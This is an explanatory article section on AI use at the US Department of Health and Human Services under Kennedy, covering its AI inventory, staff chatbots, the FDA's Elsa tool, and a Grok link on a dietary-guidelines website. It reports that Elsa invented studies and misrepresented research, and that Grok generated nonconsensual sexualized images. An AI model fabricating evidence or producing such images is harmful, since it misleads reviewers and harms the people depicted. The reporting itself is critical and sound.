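The economist Emily Oster was harsher than Florko about the food changes, calling them "minor, performative and irrelevant" and the vaccine changes "enormous and terrible", according to Environmental Health News' *Kennedy's public health agenda trades science for symbolism*. She is probably closer to the truth about health, since people expect little benefit from removing dyes. But Florko's "surprising" seems fair as a judgment about politics, because the Consumer Brands Association was arguing in 2023 that the science against Red 3 was unconvincing, and two years later it announced its own dye pledge.

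### Criticism of The Atlantic's coverage

Some critics think The Atlantic has been too soft on Kennedy. In *The Atlantic Monthly sanewashes HHS director about to issue a fraudulent report*, posted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money on 1 September 2025, Scott Lemieux attacked the magazine's lead story of that day. He complained that it mentioned Kennedy's opposition to vaccines only in an aside in the twelfth paragraph, and that it treated Kennedy and Obama as if they had much the same goal. He blamed the magazine, including everyone who could have stopped publication, and did not name the writer.

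The story was apparently the one that Aziz summarized in *New Reports Compare Michelle Obama and RFK Jr. On Different Takes*. If so, it argued that food companies' promises to Michelle Obama had achieved little and that Kennedy was relying on the same kind of promise. Walmart, for example, had applied its reductions only to its own brands. Lemieux had a point about the omission, because Kennedy's vaccine policy could do far more damage than a failed pledge on food dyes. But the story was hardly flattering to Kennedy if it expected his main food policy to fail.

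Jonathan Howard made a broader complaint at Science-Based Medicine in November 2025, accusing The Atlantic of misleading readers about COVID in children and then telling them not to worry about MAHA. Some of the COVID coverage he objected to dates from 2021, three years before Florko joined the magazine.

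## Reporting on AI in the federal health agencies

In February 2026 The Atlantic published "Drink Whole Milk, Eat Red Meat, and Use ChatGPT", an article about Kennedy's plans for AI at HHS. The copies in circulation have no byline, but the text refers to its writers as "we", so there were probably at least two. Florko may have been one of them, since he was covering Kennedy for the magazine at the time, but that isn't enough to attribute the article or its conclusions to him.

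### Kennedy's promises and the AI use inventory

The article opens in Nashville, where Kennedy was on a speaking tour. He condemned ultra-processed food, urged people to eat protein, and said that HHS was "driving AI into all of our activities". He promised that AI would transform medicine, eliminate fraud and put a virtual doctor in everyone's pocket. He had been making similar claims for months, and in May 2025 he told Congress that "the AI revolution has arrived".

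The writers compared these promises with HHS's AI use inventory, which lists how the department uses or plans to use AI. The edition HHS published in late January 2026 has roughly 400 entries, many of them mundane. HHS was using or developing chatbots to draft social media posts, redact public records and write "justifications for personnel actions". Other tools reviewed grants, summarized scientific papers or helped staff with IT problems. One entry, "AI in Slack", referred to the workplace messaging service.

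The article concluded that, at face value, this did not look like a revolution. That is fair, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how much AI is changing the department, because Slack counts as much as a tool that looks for vaccine side effects, and some of the tools were not yet in use. The Verge's *RFK Jr.'s plan to put 'AI' in everything is a disaster* made a similar complaint about Kennedy himself, who brought up AI several times in a 92-minute interview with Tucker Carlson. The Verge called the term "a uselessly vague umbrella".

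Some of the dull uses could also do harm. Florko's prison series relied on documents he got through records requests, including Nebraska's misleading consent form. An AI tool that redacts such documents could black out too much, so that a reporter may never find out what is missing, or too little, exposing somebody's medical details. An official justification for firing someone also matters a great deal to the person who loses the job.

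In its AI Strategy of 4 December 2025, HHS had set out plans to use AI to modernize the department, help scientific research and advance the MAHA agenda. Swenson (2025), in *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. turns to AI to make America healthy again*, reported that HHS called the strategy a "first step" and that it raised questions about how the department would protect health information. Those questions apply more to Kennedy's promises than to most of the uses The Atlantic picked out, because a virtual doctor would need people's medical records and a chatbot drafting a social media post would not.

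### Chatbots for staff

HHS made ChatGPT available to its whole workforce in 2025. Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill announced this in an email that quoted Kennedy's line about the AI revolution, according to 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*. O'Neill complained that emails and meetings "can distract even highly motivated people from getting things done" and said some parts of the department, including the FDA, were already using similar tools.

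A CDC employee later showed The Atlantic's writers an email encouraging everyone at the agency to experiment with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The magazine withheld the names of several HHS officials who feared losing their jobs if they spoke openly.

The CDC also has its own chatbot. The agency says that more than 10,000 staff have had over 3 million chats with it, and estimates that this has freed up 41,460 working hours and saved over $3.7 million in labour costs. That is about four hours per user in total, or less than a minute per chat. Savings that small are hard to measure, and correcting a few wrong answers could easily cancel them out.

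But the chatbot also seems to have been cheap. The CDC estimates a benefit of $6.27 for every dollar it invested, which implies a cost of roughly $600,000 if the only benefit is saved labour. By these estimates the chatbot is well worth having, though four hours per employee falls far short of what Kennedy described in Nashville.

### Elsa

The FDA had more ambitious plans for Elsa, the AI tool it launched in June 2025 to help staff with drug reviews and other agency work. *FDA rushed out agency-wide AI tool* summarizes STAT's reporting that Elsa runs on Claude and that the consulting firm Deloitte was developing it. The FDA announced that month that it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and choose which sites to inspect first.

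FDA employees, however, called the tool "rushed" and told STAT it was fit only for administrative work. They also accused officials, including then-commissioner Makary and the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk had led, of exaggerating its abilities. One employee said these officials thought AI could replace staff and cut review times, "but it decidedly cannot". The same employee said the FDA had set up no guardrails for using it.

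In July, six current and former FDA officials anonymously told CNN (2025) that Elsa could be useful for meeting notes, summaries and email templates. But CNN also reported that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real research.

AI researchers call this "hallucination". A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, so it can produce a convincing reference to a study that doesn't exist. For a drug reviewer, an invented study is probably the less dangerous mistake, because the reviewer won't find it. One FDA employee asked Elsa for a link to a legal reference and got a broken one, according to NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*. The employee already knew the reference existed, so the error was obvious.

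It is much harder to notice when Elsa misrepresents a real study, because the reviewer has to read the paper to find the mistake. Checking every summary this way would take much of the time that Elsa saves.

HHS responded to CNN's story by accusing the network of relying on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version of Elsa, and said the only thing "hallucinating" was CNN's reporting, according to Futurism. An FDA press officer, William Maloney, claimed CNN had taken the agency's information out of context. When a reporter asked him what CNN had got wrong, he didn't address the question, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*.

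One of the FDA's leaders had conceded to CNN that Elsa could "potentially hallucinate". (Futurism attributes the remark to Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, and Gizmodo attributes it to Makary.) An HHS spokesperson told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training for that reason. The spokesperson called the FDA's earlier in-house models a "failure" but said Elsa had "markedly improved efficiencies".

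HHS and its critics agree that Elsa can make things up. They disagree about whether staff should use it for scientific work, and neither side has offered much evidence. Interviews with a handful of employees can show that Elsa made serious mistakes but not how often, and HHS hasn't backed up its claim about efficiency. The complaints to STAT and CNN are more than a year old, and AI models have improved a lot since then, so HHS's point about the "current version" is stronger now than when the department made it. The FDA could test Elsa on drug applications it has already decided, by comparing the tool's summaries with those of its human reviewers.

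### Grok and the dietary guidelines

HHS also directed the public to a chatbot through its Real Food website, which promotes Kennedy's dietary guidelines and invites visitors to "use AI to get real answers about real food". According to The Atlantic's article, the feature just opens Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, in a new window. Kyle Diamantas, the head of the FDA's food programme, had promoted it as "AI integration" that would give parents "clear and concise answers at the click of a button", according to STAT News' *We tested the government's official new AI nutrition tool*.

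Reporters soon tested the chatbot. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* describes one result. Grok also answered a question about which part of the human body is the most nutritious. The tests show how little work HHS had put into the feature, because a chatbot designed for nutrition advice could have refused such questions. They don't show that many visitors were in danger, since few people will ask a government website about these things.

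Grok's answers to more ordinary questions were also awkward for Kennedy, because they did not always match his views. Kennedy had recently announced at the country's largest cattle trade show that "beef is back on the menu". In an article posted by the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, the writer asked Grok for the healthiest sources of protein. The answer listed plant proteins, fish, lean poultry and eggs, and recommended limiting red meat, much as the American Heart Association does. *RFK Jr. food pyramid site links to Grok* also describes Grok as a critic of Kennedy's guidelines, and STAT News found that its review of the new food pyramid was mixed.

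Visitors may have got better advice on red meat from Grok than from the website that sent them there, but that was luck, because HHS doesn't run Grok and xAI could change its answers without consulting any nutritionist at the department. An expert told STAT News that AI "holds promise" as a cheap and convenient source of personal nutrition advice. That seems right, but it is a reason to build or choose a tool carefully.

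Consumer and civil rights groups had a more serious objection to Grok. The chatbot had recently generated sexualized images of women without their consent, as well as images that appeared to show minors. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told Nextgov/FCW (2026) that it was "reckless" for the administration to keep steering people to Grok, and wanted all federal agencies to stop using it until someone independent had shown it was safe. The images are a good reason not to send parents to Grok from a government website, although they have no bearing on whether its dietary advice is sound.

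### Vaccine side effects

The AI use inventory included a generative AI tool that HHS was developing to find patterns in a national database of reports about vaccines and suggest hypotheses about the harm that vaccines might cause. This tool worried experts much more than the IT bots did. They feared that Kennedy would use the results to further his campaign against vaccines, according to an article posted by NJ ACTS, a medical research alliance in New Jersey. The Verge had also warned that his plans for AI could affect the tracking of side effects.

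This fear is reasonable because people report illnesses that began after a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused them. When millions of people get a vaccine, some will have a stroke or a seizure the following week by coincidence. A program that searches for links between many vaccines and many illnesses will find some that are due to chance. Researchers can test a suspected link by comparing people who got the vaccine with similar people who did not. But Kennedy, whose department has already cut the list of recommended childhood vaccines, might act on a suspected link before researchers test it.

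The previous year's inventory shows that the tool had been in development since late 2023, more than a year before Kennedy took office. The database exists to give early warning of rare side effects, so a tool that found them sooner would also be useful to a health secretary who trusted vaccines. HHS had not deployed the tool when it published the inventory.

### Medicare and fraud

Kennedy's promise about fraud has met practical problems since The Atlantic's article appeared. Medicare, which mainly covers older Americans, is testing AI in preapproval, the process of deciding whether to cover a treatment before the patient gets it. KFF Health News' *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that the trial is meant partly to reduce fraud. In June 2026, KFF Health News published its own story on the trial, headlined "Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays".

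Refusing a fraudulent claim is easier than recovering the money later, which is a good argument for checking claims in advance. But honest patients have to wait for the same checks, and a mistake in preapproval can delay someone's treatment, whereas a wrong answer from a CDC chatbot may waste a few minutes of an employee's time.
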